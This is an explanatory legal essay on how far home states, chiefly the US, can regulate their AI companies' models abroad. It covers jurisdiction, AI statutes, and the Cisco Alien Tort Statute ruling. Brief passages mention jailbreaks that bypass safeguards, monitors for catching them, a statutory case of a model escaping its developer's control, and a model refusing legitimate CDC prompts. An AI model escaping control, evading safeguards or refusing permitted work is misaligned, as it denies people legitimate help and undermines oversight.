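# Can a country govern how its AI companies' models are used abroad?

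## What does it mean for a country to govern its AI companies abroad?

Companies in a few countries, chiefly the United States and China, build the most capable AI models, and people almost everywhere use them. A company's home state is the country where it has its legal seat or headquarters. A host state is a country where people use the company's models but the company has no base. Home-country governance of AI means the home state sets and enforces rules on what its companies' models do in host states, or on what people there do with them. In the more familiar arrangement, a host state regulates foreign products that enter its own market.

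The United States tried a blunt form of home-country control in June 2026, when the Commerce Department put two models made by the San Francisco company Anthropic under export controls, Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026). The order barred all foreign nationals from the models, and Anthropic switched them off for every customer in response, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

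Human rights law mostly lets states choose whether to regulate what their companies do abroad. Under the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), states have no general duty to do so, but they are not generally forbidden from doing so if they have a recognised basis for jurisdiction. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the principles, but they create no new legal obligations. Some campaigners for a binding treaty claim that companies' home states already have a duty to regulate them abroad. *The home state duty to regulate TNCS abroad* (TNCs are transnational corporations), a paper from the Danish Institute for Human Rights, disputes that claim.

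### Making rules, trying cases, compelling obedience

Lawyers divide a state's authority into three kinds of jurisdiction because different rules govern each. The standard American definitions come from the *Restatement (Fourth)*, the American Law Institute's 2018 summary of foreign relations law. *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction* (Ryngaert, 2021) quotes and criticises this summary.

Jurisdiction to prescribe is the authority to make law for persons, property or conduct. Congress would exercise it by forbidding American AI companies to sell models for mass surveillance in any country. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the authority to apply law to persons or things, mainly through courts and tribunals. A federal court in California would exercise it by hearing a claim from a journalist abroad whom local police had tracked with an American model. Jurisdiction to enforce is the power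 to compel compliance, as when officials fine a developer or make it cut off a customer.

A state's powers do not extend equally far abroad. The classic authority is the *Lotus* case, which the Permanent Court of International Justice decided in 1927. In August 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight Turkish sailors and passengers, and Turkey prosecuted a French officer. France argued that Turkey had to point to a rule of international law permitting the prosecution. The court rejected that argument. It held that a state may not exercise its power in another state's territory without permission, but has "a wide measure of discretion" to apply its laws and courts to events abroad.

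The US government can make a rule about an American AI company's servers in Frankfurt and punish the company in California for breaking it, but it cannot send marshals to Frankfurt to shut the servers down. Unless the host state cooperates, the home state can enforce its rules only through the people and property the company keeps at home.

### The accepted grounds for regulating conduct abroad

The modern test for making law about foreign conduct is a "genuine connection" between the state and what it regulates. Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality* lists six traditional grounds for such laws, four of which matter most here.

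- Territory covers conduct inside the state's borders, such as training a model in California.
- Nationality covers what a state's own citizens, residents and companies do anywhere. The US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act uses it to forbid American businesses to bribe foreign officials.
- Effects covers foreign conduct with a substantial effect at home. American antitrust law reaches foreign cartels on this ground.
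- Security, which lawyers call the protective principle, covers foreigners' acts abroad against the state's basic interests. Espionage and counterfeiting are the usual examples.

The other two are harm to a state's nationals abroad, and universal jurisdiction over crimes such as piracy and genocide.

A home state has a strong claim under this list because it can rely on both territory and nationality. A country that hosts foreign companies' models has to rely more on effects if it wants to regulate the developer itself. Caputo, Belfield and colleagues suggested this approach for Britain in *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (2024), with a clause covering companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the United Kingdom.

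Territorial jurisdiction is harder to establish when a model answers over the internet. Ryngaert doubts that clearing a dollar payment through an American bank account ties a foreign transaction closely enough to the United States to justify jurisdiction. A similar doubt applies to a foreign developer that only rents American servers. This matters little for an American developer, because the United States can claim jurisdiction based on nationality alone.

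Two states can both have a valid ground for regulating the same conduct, and customary international law has no rule for deciding which prevails. The American Law Institute's 1987 *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States* required a state with a valid ground to also weigh its interests against those of other states. The 2018 edition dropped this as a rule of international law, on the view that states do not behave that way in practice. Ryngaert agrees that they do not, but argues that broader principles, such as non-intervention and proportionality, still impose some restraint. Even so, a company could receive contradictory orders from two governments, each acting within its rights.

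Such conflicts are likely to become more common. Laws that explicitly apply abroad, long familiar in competition policy, are spreading into data and consumer protection, according to a comparison of nearly twenty jurisdictions. The law professor Hannah Buxbaum reported on the comparison at a January 2026 panel, summarised in Transnational Litigation Blog's *Extraterritoriality in Flux* (2026). She regards the underlying problem as more geopolitical than legal.

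### The American presumption

The tighter limits on American law are domestic. Courts presume that a federal statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. The Supreme Court set out the current version of this presumption against extraterritoriality in *Abitron v. Hetronic* (2023). Hetronic, an American maker of remote controls for construction equipment, had won about $96 million from six foreign parties that put its trademarks on products they sold mostly in Europe. The Court threw out the judgment and sent the case back.

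Its method has two steps. A court first asks whether Congress has "affirmatively and unmistakably" told it to apply the provision to foreign conduct. The trademark statute failed this test even though it covered all commerce that Congress may lawfully regulate. If a provision fails, the court identifies the statute's "focus", meaning what it is meant to regulate or protect, and asks whether the conduct relevant to that focus took place in the United States. The justices split five to four on this second step. The minority would have allowed a claim whenever the focus itself, here consumer confusion, occurred in the United States.

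The reach of an AI statute therefore depends a good deal on how Congress words it. Suppose a statute penalised releasing an untested model and did not mention geography. The developer decides on and carries out the release at its headquarters, so a court could well treat the case as domestic even if all the victims lived abroad. If the statute instead penalised using a model to stalk someone, it would probably fail both steps when the stalker was in another country.

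Congress can override the presumption. After an appeals court held that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails stored in Europe, Congress passed the CLOUD Act of 2018, which requires American companies to produce data under a warrant or subpoena wherever they store it. In *AI regulation*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold treat the act as a model case of a government closing a legal gap created by borders. When Congress does apply a law abroad, courts may interpret it very broadly. Maggie Gardner, another speaker at the January panel, pointed to a case in which Motorola won more than $540 million from the radio maker Hytera. The trade secrets part of the award covered sales worldwide, and the American link was that Hytera had shown the radio at US trade shows.

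The federal presumption does not bind the states, which have their own rules. California's supreme court has applied the state's securities fraud statute to fraud committed in California, wherever the sale took place. That approach could matter for AI because many leading developers have their headquarters in the state.

### How a model reaches another country

A law does little if nobody can detect the use it forbids. Who can detect or stop that use depends largely on who holds the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer.

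The simplest route is direct hosted access. A user abroad opens a website or app, or connects software to the developer's service, and the model runs on servers the developer controls. This route lets the developer see the most about how its model is used. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the commercial version of Anthropic's model Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. Anthropic also required 30-day retention of customer data for its Fable 5 model to study attempts to bypass the safeguards. With hosted access, the developer can close one account or withdraw the whole model.

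Many businesses instead buy access from a cloud company. According to an AWS re:Post answer based on the company's documentation, Amazon's Bedrock service copies the model into accounts that the developer cannot enter, so the developer sees neither customers' prompts nor the logs. This separation depends on contracts as much as engineering, and it can change quickly. InfoQ (2026) reported complaints in June that customers who used Fable 5 through Bedrock had to share their data with Anthropic. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, argued that this destroyed Bedrock's value as neutral ground. AWS now lists the data-sharing setting as a legacy option and tells customers that it passes no content to developers.

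Amazon itself monitors how customers use Fable 5 on Bedrock. Under AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* policy, it keeps all Fable 5 traffic for up to 30 days, with a temporary exemption for some customers. Its staff may review what automated filters flag, and it can suspend a customer who breaks the terms. A regulator who wants to know what a foreign customer did with Fable 5 on Bedrock would have to ask Amazon, since Anthropic may not know. Both companies are American, but if the reseller were foreign, the home state might have no direct authority over the only firm with the records.

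A developer can also sell through a subsidiary in the host state. The same servers may answer the same prompts, but the subsidiary is a separate company under foreign law. The bribery statute defines an American business by where it is organised or has its principal place of business, so a subsidiary set up and run abroad falls outside the definition. In job discrimination law, Congress instead chose to protect US citizens who work abroad for foreign companies controlled by American ones. An AI statute would also have to either cover or exclude the foreign subsidiaries of American developers.

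With a private installation, the customer runs the model inside its own closed systems. The best-documented example is Claude Gov, a set of models for American national security agencies. The district court found it undisputed that Anthropic has no direct view of how the Department of War (the Defense Department) uses the model and no technical means of enforcing its usage policy. A monitor records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic cannot read them and the monitor cannot intervene. Newsday (2026) reported that Anthropic had told an appeals court in April that it cannot manipulate Claude once the model is inside classified military networks. In that case, the customer was the home government. If a foreign interior ministry had the same arrangement, the home state could control the original sale and perhaps later updates, but it would see very little of what happened in between.

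Finally, some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. They cannot monitor or recall those copies, and Caputo and colleagues note that harms from them are harder to attribute to the developer.

### Rules on the model and rules on its use

A home state can regulate the model, for instance by requiring tests before release or training that makes the model refuse certain requests. It can also regulate use by setting who may have access and for what purposes. Rules on the model stay in effect wherever it is used, but rules on use need someone to apply them, either where the model is used or at the server.

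The first approach may avoid the problem of extraterritoriality almost entirely, because the regulated conduct happens at home, where *Abitron* is no obstacle. The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* (2025), which criticizes state laws in New York and Colorado, argues that developers cannot train a separate model for each jurisdiction. Training takes months and cannot be divided by region, so a rule that changes it takes effect everywhere. The article objects to this effect on other American states, but a home country could use it to reduce harms abroad.

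Models are probably less uniform than the argument implies. Claude Gov, for example, is a variant for particular customers and has fewer live safeguards than the commercial version. A developer could presumably supply a less restricted version to a foreign buyer too, unless the rule covered every version the developer ships.

Rules on the model are also crude. In 2025 the ordinary commercial Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to arrange suitable access. A question about a pathogen can be routine when it comes from a disease agency but alarming when it comes from someone else. Surveillance poses the same difficulty, because sorting a list of names looks the same whether or not the police have a warrant. Determined users can also get past refusals. Anthropic suspects that no developer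 can currently make a model fully resistant to "jailbreaks", which are techniques for bypassing safeguards.

Rules on use can make finer distinctions, but their effect depends on how well they can be enforced. Anthropic's policy for the Department of War prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but within the department's own systems these prohibitions were only contract terms.

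### Five tests

Whether a home state actually governs the use of its companies' models abroad, or has only legislated about it, comes down to five questions.

1. Does the law reach the conduct? International law will seldom stop a home state from regulating its own companies. The wording of the statute more often will.
2. Can anyone detect a breach? Someone needs both the records and a reason to look at them. In a private installation the only party with the records is the customer, who may also be the wrongdoer.
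3. Can the state compel the company? This depends on what the company has within the state's territory. Lancieri and colleagues point out that digital businesses can move their operations more cheaply than firms with large physical assets. Google, for example, scanned books in the United States to stay clear of European copyright law. They also find that such evasion is fairly rare, partly because firms expect governments to respond.
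4. Can the state stop one use without stopping all of them? If the only available measure is to turn a model off, it falls on every lawful user too, as it did in June 2026. A government that knows this may hesitate to act at all over a harm that affects a few people in another country.
5. Can an injured person abroad get a remedy? The Guiding Principles start from the need to match rights with effective remedies, and a fine paid to the home state's treasury does nothing for the person harmed. That person needs a court willing to hear the claim and a legal duty that the company broke. Proof is a further difficulty, since the best evidence may be in usage logs that the company holds for only 30 days.

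## Do today's AI laws cover what a company's models do in other countries?

Suppose a police force outside the United States opens an account with an American frontier lab, a company whose AI models are among the most capable. Officers upload social media posts, membership lists and travel records, and ask the model to rank people by how likely they are to organise protests against the government. They then arrest the first 200 people on the list. The model works as its developer intended, and the arrests are legal where they happen.

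None of the main AI laws in California, New York, the European Union or China forbids the lab from serving this customer, and Congress has passed no AI statute that does. California's law plausibly covers harm anywhere in the world, but it covers so few kinds of harm that the arrests fall outside it. The European act covers many more kinds, but it applies mostly within the European market, and China's rules apply only within the Chinese market.

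### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. All of them must notify the state of serious incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report on their risk assessments when they release a new model.

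The definition of catastrophic risk, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the act, has two parts. The first is scale: a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of property damage. The second is what the model did to contribute to it. There are three possibilities:

- It gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
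- Without meaningful human oversight, it carried out a cyberattack, or did something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It escaped the control of its developer or user.

The definition doesn't depend on where the victims live or where the property is. An epidemic that someone started in Jakarta with a Californian model's help would count, just as one that began in Fresno would. The act also defines "deploy" without reference to location, as making a model available to a third party, so a launch only in India would trigger the same public report as a launch in Los Angeles.

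A developer headquartered in California would probably have a weak objection if it relied on courts' presumption that the state's statutes apply only within its borders. The company writes its framework, publishes it and reports incidents in California, and deaths abroad are relevant only as a measure of the risk it has to manage.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text (New York State Senate, 2026) defines catastrophic risk the same way as California's SB 53, so the victims can again be anywhere. But section 1425 limits the act to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". SB 53 has no such clause, so it may apply to developers outside California, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's comparison of the two acts, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with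 California Law*.

New York's act applies to a model as a whole, not to each use of it, so a lab that offers a model to New Yorkers has to consider that model's catastrophic risks everywhere. But a lab might build and run a version of the model outside New York and supply it only to foreign customers. If a court treated that version as a separate model, New York's act would not apply to it, though California's still would.

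Both acts almost certainly cover the model in the police example, but the arrests are not a catastrophic risk under either. Ranking dissidents is not weapons assistance, and the model has not escaped anyone's control. The list of crimes does not include false imprisonment, and in any case officers read the ranking and decided whom to detain. If 60 of the prisoners died in custody, their deaths would meet the numerical threshold but not the second part of the definition.

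Both acts also exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from catastrophic risk. Foreign governments get no such exemption, so the police force could not rely on it. But if American forces used a model in a lawful operation that killed more than 50 people abroad, the risk of those deaths would not count as catastrophic. Although the exclusion does not mention geography, it may be the most important geographical limit in either act for people in some countries.

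The California and New York acts do somewhat better at getting information from developers. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California and 72 hours to report one to New York. California's act lists the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies as possible recipients of those reports. New York's office may pass them to "other governmental entities", which is broad enough to include a foreign regulator. A host state could therefore learn of a danger from New York, though it has no right to be told.

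Checking what developers report is harder. Kwon and Casper's *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the models that companies use internally, found no independent means of verification in either act. Illinois recently approved a law, SB 315, that does require outside evaluation, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS also found that the newer state bills have dropped a vetoed Californian bill's "kill switch" requirement, a duty to be able to shut a model down completely.

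People injured by a model abroad get no compensation under these acts. Only the state attorney general can seek penalties for breaking the safety rules, and those penalties are capped at $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for a repeat violation in New York. New York's RAISE Act expressly creates no private right to sue, so New Yorkers can't get compensation under it either.

### The European Union

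In the EU's AI Act, "providers" are companies that develop AI systems and "deployers" are those that use them professionally. Under Article 2, the act covers three main groups: providers that put systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based; deployers established or located in the EU; and providers and deployers outside the EU if their system's output "is used in the Union".

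The EU's rules apply widely to foreign companies. An American lab that sells in France has to comply, and so may an Indian firm that screens job applicants for a German employer. In these cases the EU is acting as a host state, protecting people in its own market. Its power as a home state, over what European developers such as the French company Mistral do abroad, is much less developed. If Mistral sold a model only in Brazil and the model's output stayed there, the main provisions would not apply.

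In the police example, the American lab is already subject to the act if it sells its model in Europe. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks. CSIS points out that these include rights violations and large-scale manipulation, which American state laws leave out. However, Article 3 defines a systemic risk as one with a significant impact on the Union market, so a wave of arrests of dissidents in one distant country would rarely qualify.

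If the list included an exile in Paris, and the police sent it to French officers who acted on it, the output would be used in the Union. The act could then apply to both the lab and the foreign police force. But Article 2(4) exempts foreign authorities that use AI under law enforcement agreements with the EU or its member states, provided there are adequate safeguards for people's rights.

Critics of the EU's AI Act have focused on exports. Article 5 bans some uses of AI, including social scoring, predicting crime from profiling alone, and inferring political opinions from biometric data. When negotiators agreed the act in December 2023, Amnesty International accused them of a double standard because European companies could still sell systems abroad that the EU had judged too harmful to allow at home.

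The critics are right that the AI Act's ban on selling Article 5 systems applies only to the Union market, so it does not cover a sale from Lyon to a ministry on another continent. The omission seems deliberate. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a clause that would have covered companies in the Union that supply these systems outside it, but the final act does not contain the clause.

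The criticism needs two qualifications. First, Article 5 bans use as well as sale, and Article 2 covers deployers established in the Union without mentioning where they operate. Read literally, the act would forbid a European contractor to run a banned system on a foreign police force's behalf, even though the contractor could sell the force the same system. Second, a 2021 EU export control regulation lets national authorities require a licence for surveillance technology that a buyer may use for internal repression. That regulation covers products specially designed for covert surveillance, so it probably doesn't apply to a general-purpose language model. The EU's due diligence law, discussed in a later section, regulates the exporting company's conduct instead.

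### China

China's main rules for chatbots and similar products are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. Article 2 applies them to services offered to the public in mainland China. It exempts companies and research bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering such a service to the mainland public.

A Chinese lab that sold only to foreigners would therefore have no obligations under the measures. If the police force in the example bought its model from that lab instead of an American one, the measures would not cover the sale for two separate reasons, because the customer is abroad and because it is not "the public". Article 20 covers the reverse case, letting the authorities act against services from abroad that reach mainland users and break Chinese rules. China's October 2026 notice on technology exports, which a later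 section covers, rests on different powers.

The EU and China both focused their laws on their own markets. California's law requires less of developers than the EU's does, but it sets no geographical limit on the harm they must consider. The legislature may not have thought about whether to set one, since its findings mention benefits for Californians but don't mention people abroad.

### Washington's voluntary measures

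The US federal government has relied on cooperation with the labs. The White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on 2 June 2026, told agencies to design a voluntary framework for testing models before release. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", based on how well they can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.

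The order does not bind the labs. Its section on frontier models says that it does not authorize compulsory licensing, and a closing clause says that the order gives no one, American or foreign, an enforceable right. The order also has no provision on how customers abroad use a model. But it left agencies' existing powers intact, including the export controls that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic ten days later.

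One part of the order could apply if the police in the example had used the model to break into activists' phones. They might then have violated the main American computer crime statute, which can cover foreign computers whose use affects American commerce. Under the order, the attorney general must give priority to such crimes. Prosecuting another government's police would probably be harder, though, and the statute would not make the lab responsible merely for supplying the model.

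The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, now part of SpaceX, agreed to four layers of control, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. The named dangers include cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems unintentionally.

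The accord originally had no deadlines. The companies have now agreed to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards in place, and they will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. Stan notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

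President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no regulatory requirements. If its controls stopped a model from attacking a foreign hospital's network, they would help people abroad. They would do little to stop the police force, because its officers could draw up their list even if an auditor found every control working. Amazon, which resells Anthropic's models, has not signed the accord.

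### Three proposals in Congress

As of early December 2026, members of Congress had made three substantial proposals on frontier AI, but none had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

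- The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced it in July with requirements for audits and incident reports. Obernolte said it would "protect Americans from catastrophic risk", as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported. Representative Lori Trahan's later revision would set no binding federal safety standards.
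- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues regard this as formalising what the administration already does, despite the disclaimer in its June order.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

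A power to block a model before release would protect people everywhere from whatever made that model dangerous. The presumption against extraterritoriality would be little obstacle, since American developers make their release decisions in the United States. But a regulator would be judging the model as a whole, and could approve it as safe for general release without ever learning that a foreign police force was among the customers.

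The liability clause in the SAFE AI Act comes closest to giving an injured foreigner a remedy, but whether it would do so depends on its final wording. If Congress did not mention injuries abroad, a court would have to decide whether the clause focused on the injury or on the developer's conduct, much of which happens in the United States. Neither reading would help the dissidents, because the model did what its customer asked and so took no unintended action they could sue over.

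### Do safety rules at home protect foreigners anyway?

Some supporters of domestic regulation would say that these territorial limits matter less than they seem to, because labs sell the same model everywhere, so any safety that a home law adds also reaches other countries. Caputo and colleagues made a related case for British legislation. They predicted a "London Effect", in which well-designed domestic rules would shape what companies do elsewhere.

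This argument is good for some dangers. Training that stops a model from helping someone make a pathogen works in any country, and an epidemic would cross borders anyway. Similarly, the June executive order directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates patches. Hospitals in Nairobi run much of the same software as hospitals in Ohio, and they can install the patches without having any rights under American law.

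People abroad benefit from such a law only if it changes the model and they get the same version. SB 53 lets each developer set its own risk thresholds and safeguards, then requires it to follow them, so a careful developer may change nothing. A lab that makes variants like Claude Gov need not give foreigners the same version. Safeguards may also work less well in some languages than in others. SB 53 requires developers to list the languages a model supports, but not to show that its safeguards work in each one.

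Rules that affect how a model behaves abroad can restrict users there without protecting them. China's 2023 measures forbid content that incites subversion of state power. When DeepSeek's chatbot became popular abroad in January 2025, users found that it refused questions about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. China's speech restrictions therefore affected these users, even though the measures gave them no protection.

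Even where the argument holds, it applies only to harms that the home country chose to regulate. American state laws don't cover an incident that kills ten people, because their threshold is 50 victims, and they don't cover censorship, discrimination or wrongful arrest at any scale. A legislature could easily fix some of these gaps by lowering the threshold or adding false imprisonment to the list of crimes. Developers would then have to plan for those harms in every country.

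Harm that the customer intends is much harder to prevent in this way. Suppose a law required labs to train their models never to rank people by how likely they are to organise politically. That would stop the police force from using the models to do this, but it would also stop a trade union looking for local representatives and an opposition party recruiting volunteers. To tell these customers apart, a lab would have to know who each one was and what they meant to do with the names. No AI law now in force in California, the EU or China requires a lab to find that out about a police force abroad.

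## What happened when people harmed abroad sued under international human rights law?

From 1980 until June 2026, foreigners could sometimes sue in American federal courts over torture, forced labour and similar abuses, even when these happened in another country. They relied on the Alien Tort Statute, a one-sentence provision of a 1789 law. A tort is a civil wrong, such as assault, for which a court can award damages. The Supreme Court ended nearly all of these suits in a case against Cisco, the Californian maker of networking equipment. The plaintiffs accused Cisco of building a system that helped the Chinese authorities find members of a banned religious movement. Few American cases have been closer to a claim against an AI lab whose customer hunts dissidents.

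### From torturers to companies

The statute lets federal courts hear "any civil action by an alien for a tort only" if the tort violated international law or an American treaty. It does not mention torture or any other particular wrong, and it does not expressly give anyone a right to sue for damages, which lawyers call a cause of action. Much of the later litigation was about whether judges could supply a cause of action that Congress had not written.

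When the first Congress passed the statute in 1789, it was thinking mainly of diplomats. According to the history in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026), an assault on a French official in Philadelphia had caused a diplomatic row in the 1780s, and the national government had no courts that could deal with it. Hardly anyone used the statute for almost two hundred years after it passed.

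*Filártiga v. Peña-Irala* (1980) revived the Alien Tort Statute. A Paraguayan family sued a former official, whom they had found living in Brooklyn, for torturing and killing their son in Paraguay in 1976. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held that torture by a state official violates international law and that the family could sue under the statute. The family won ten million dollars but never collected it. The ruling led to many similar suits in the 1980s and 1990s, as the law professor Stephen Vladeck recounts in *The Rise and Fall of the Alien Tort Statute*.

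The next suits were against companies. In 1996 villagers from Myanmar sued the American oil company Unocal, saying that soldiers who guarded its pipeline had enslaved, tortured and raped them. EarthRights' *Alien Tort Statute*, an account by the villagers' own lawyers, describes it as the first such suit against a corporation that a court allowed to proceed. The parties settled in 2005. Suits of this kind often accused a company of aiding and abetting, which means helping someone else to commit the abuse. A claim against a technology supplier will usually need that theory, because the supplier does not commit the abuse itself.

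Congress has passed only one law on torture claims of this kind, the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991. It lets victims of torture, and the families of people killed without trial, sue an individual who acted under a foreign state's authority. American citizens can use it as well as foreigners, unlike the 1789 statute, which is only for foreigners. But the Supreme Court held in 2012 that "individual" means a human being, so nobody can sue a company under the act.

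### Four rulings that narrowed the statute

The Supreme Court first interpreted the 1789 statute in *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004). Mexicans working for the US Drug Enforcement Administration had kidnapped a Mexican doctor, held him overnight and flown him to Texas to face trial over the murder of an American agent. After a judge acquitted him, he sued one of the kidnappers for arbitrary detention. The Court rejected the claim because international law had no clear rule against such a short detention, but it let judges recognise new claims under strict conditions.

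A plaintiff first had to rely on a rule about as clear and widely accepted as the three that the English jurist William Blackstone listed in 1769. Those were the rules against piracy, violating ambassadors' rights, and breaking official promises of safe passage. The judge then had to decide whether allowing the claim was wise, given the risks to foreign relations and Congress's role in making law.

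In *Kiobel v. Royal Dutch Petroleum* (2013), Nigerians living in the United States accused foreign oil companies of helping Nigeria's military attack protesters in the Niger Delta. The Supreme Court applied the presumption that American laws do not cover conduct abroad, and held that a claim must "touch and concern" American territory strongly enough to overcome it. This claim did not, and the number of new suits fell sharply after the ruling.

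In *Jesner v. Arab Bank* (2018), foreign victims of terrorist attacks in the Middle East accused a Jordanian bank of moving money for the groups responsible, partly through its New York branch. The US Supreme Court held that foreign corporations cannot be sued under the Alien Tort Statute. After that, a claim under the statute against a Chinese AI company such as DeepSeek would have failed even if the company had acted entirely in California.

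*Nestlé USA v. Doe* (2021) made it harder to sue American companies. Traffickers had taken children from Mali to Côte d'Ivoire and put them to work on cocoa farms. As adults, they sued Nestlé USA and Cargill for contributing to their enslavement. The Court held that "general corporate activity" in the United States, such as making operational decisions, was not enough to make the claim domestic. Three justices wanted to bar new claims altogether, but Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Amy Coney Barrett did not join that part of the opinion.

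### What the plaintiffs won

*Has the Alien Tort Statute Made a Difference?* (2022), by Ewell, Hathaway and Nohle, counted every case under the statute that produced a published opinion between 1789 and June 2021. They gave the main figures in a post of the same name on Transnational Litigation Blog.

| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Cases with a published opinion | 300 |
| Judgments for the plaintiffs on the statute | 52 |
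| Money judgments that survived appeal | 25 |
| Money awards apparently collected, and then only in part | 6 |
| Settlements before a judgment on the merits | 33 |

Plaintiffs won about one case in six and collected some money from about one judgment in nine. More than half of the settlements were in suits against corporations, and some were for millions of dollars. Because plaintiffs rarely collected on a verdict, the practical threat to a company was probably the cost of a long case and the pressure to settle.

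The count leaves out suits that ended without a published opinion, some of which may have settled quietly. It also captures little of what many plaintiffs wanted. In interviews, people who had taken part in the cases mostly described success as telling the truth in public, exposing those responsible and regaining some dignity. Those benefits are real, but a company may not change what it sells if it has to expose its records but pay nothing.

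### The case against Cisco

Thirteen Chinese nationals and one American citizen sued Cisco and two of its executives in 2011. Each either practiced Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Chinese Communist Party outlawed in 1999, or was related to a practitioner who had died or disappeared. The courts assumed their allegations were true, without a trial, to decide whether the law allowed the claim.

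According to the complaint, the Chinese Communist Party wanted a national surveillance system, the Golden Shield, to track Falun Gong members online, but Chinese engineers lacked the expertise to build it. Cisco campaigned for the work. Its marketing material in China promised to serve the *douzheng*, or violent struggle, against Falun Gong, and its internal files called practitioners "viruses". After the party chose Cisco in 2001, engineers working in the United States designed a system that identified individual practitioners from patterns in their internet activity. Cisco later added video surveillance, which the authorities combined with facial recognition to identify practitioners at protests. Officials arrested and tortured thousands of people. They also used stored information about prisoners' families to threaten the prisoners into renouncing their beliefs.

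Cisco argued that it sold general-purpose equipment. "We make switchers and routers. We don't sell instruments of torture," its lawyer Sullivan told the appeals court, according to Daily Journal's *7 dissents as 9th Circuit revives case*. The free-market Washington Legal Foundation added in a brief supporting Cisco that the company had sold lawfully under Commerce Department rules (WLF, 2026). That is a weaker answer to these allegations, because permission to export networking equipment does not obviously include permission to tailor it for finding a religious minority.

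A district court in California dismissed the suit against Cisco in 2014, but the Ninth Circuit revived it in *Doe I v. Cisco Systems, Inc* (2023). The appeals court held that international law recognises liability for aiding and abetting, and that the plaintiffs had alleged enough to meet the standard. It also found that the territorial limits set in *Kiobel* and *Nestlé* did not bar the claim, because much of Cisco's alleged help came from inside the United States. In 2024 the full court refused to rehear the case, with six judges dissenting, and Cisco petitioned the Supreme Court.

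### How the Supreme Court decided it

The justices ruled for Cisco on 23 June 2026, fifteen years after the suit began. They had agreed to decide whether anyone could sue for aiding and abetting. Six of them went further on the 1789 statute, holding that courts may not create any new cause of action under it, even against a person who commits torture directly.

Justice Barrett's majority opinion rests on the separation of powers. The statute only gives courts jurisdiction, and the power to create a right to sue belongs to Congress, which the Constitution authorises to "define and punish" offences against international law. Since *Sosa*, the Court has held in other areas that judges must refuse to create a new right to damages if there is one sound reason to think Congress might hesitate to create it. Barrett found two such reasons that apply to every claim under the statute. Judging foreign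 governments' conduct can damage foreign relations, and Congress has already provided a narrower remedy in the 1991 torture act. No new claim could therefore meet *Sosa*'s second condition. She concluded that without a right to sue for the abuse itself, there can be no right to sue for aiding it.

Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Thomas, Alito, Gorsuch and Kavanaugh joined her. The Court left in place the earlier assumption that plaintiffs can sue over Blackstone's three offences.

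The American plaintiff had a separate claim against the two executives under the torture act, which covers anyone who "subjects" another person to torture. The Court rejected the claim by eight votes to one. The majority noted that the act never mentions aiding and abetting, and read "subjects" as requiring a closer causal link between the defendant and the victim. It accepted that someone who orders torture can be liable. Justices Jackson and Kagan agreed with the result but not all of the reasoning, because they thought Congress could create accomplice liability without using the exact words "aiding and abetting".

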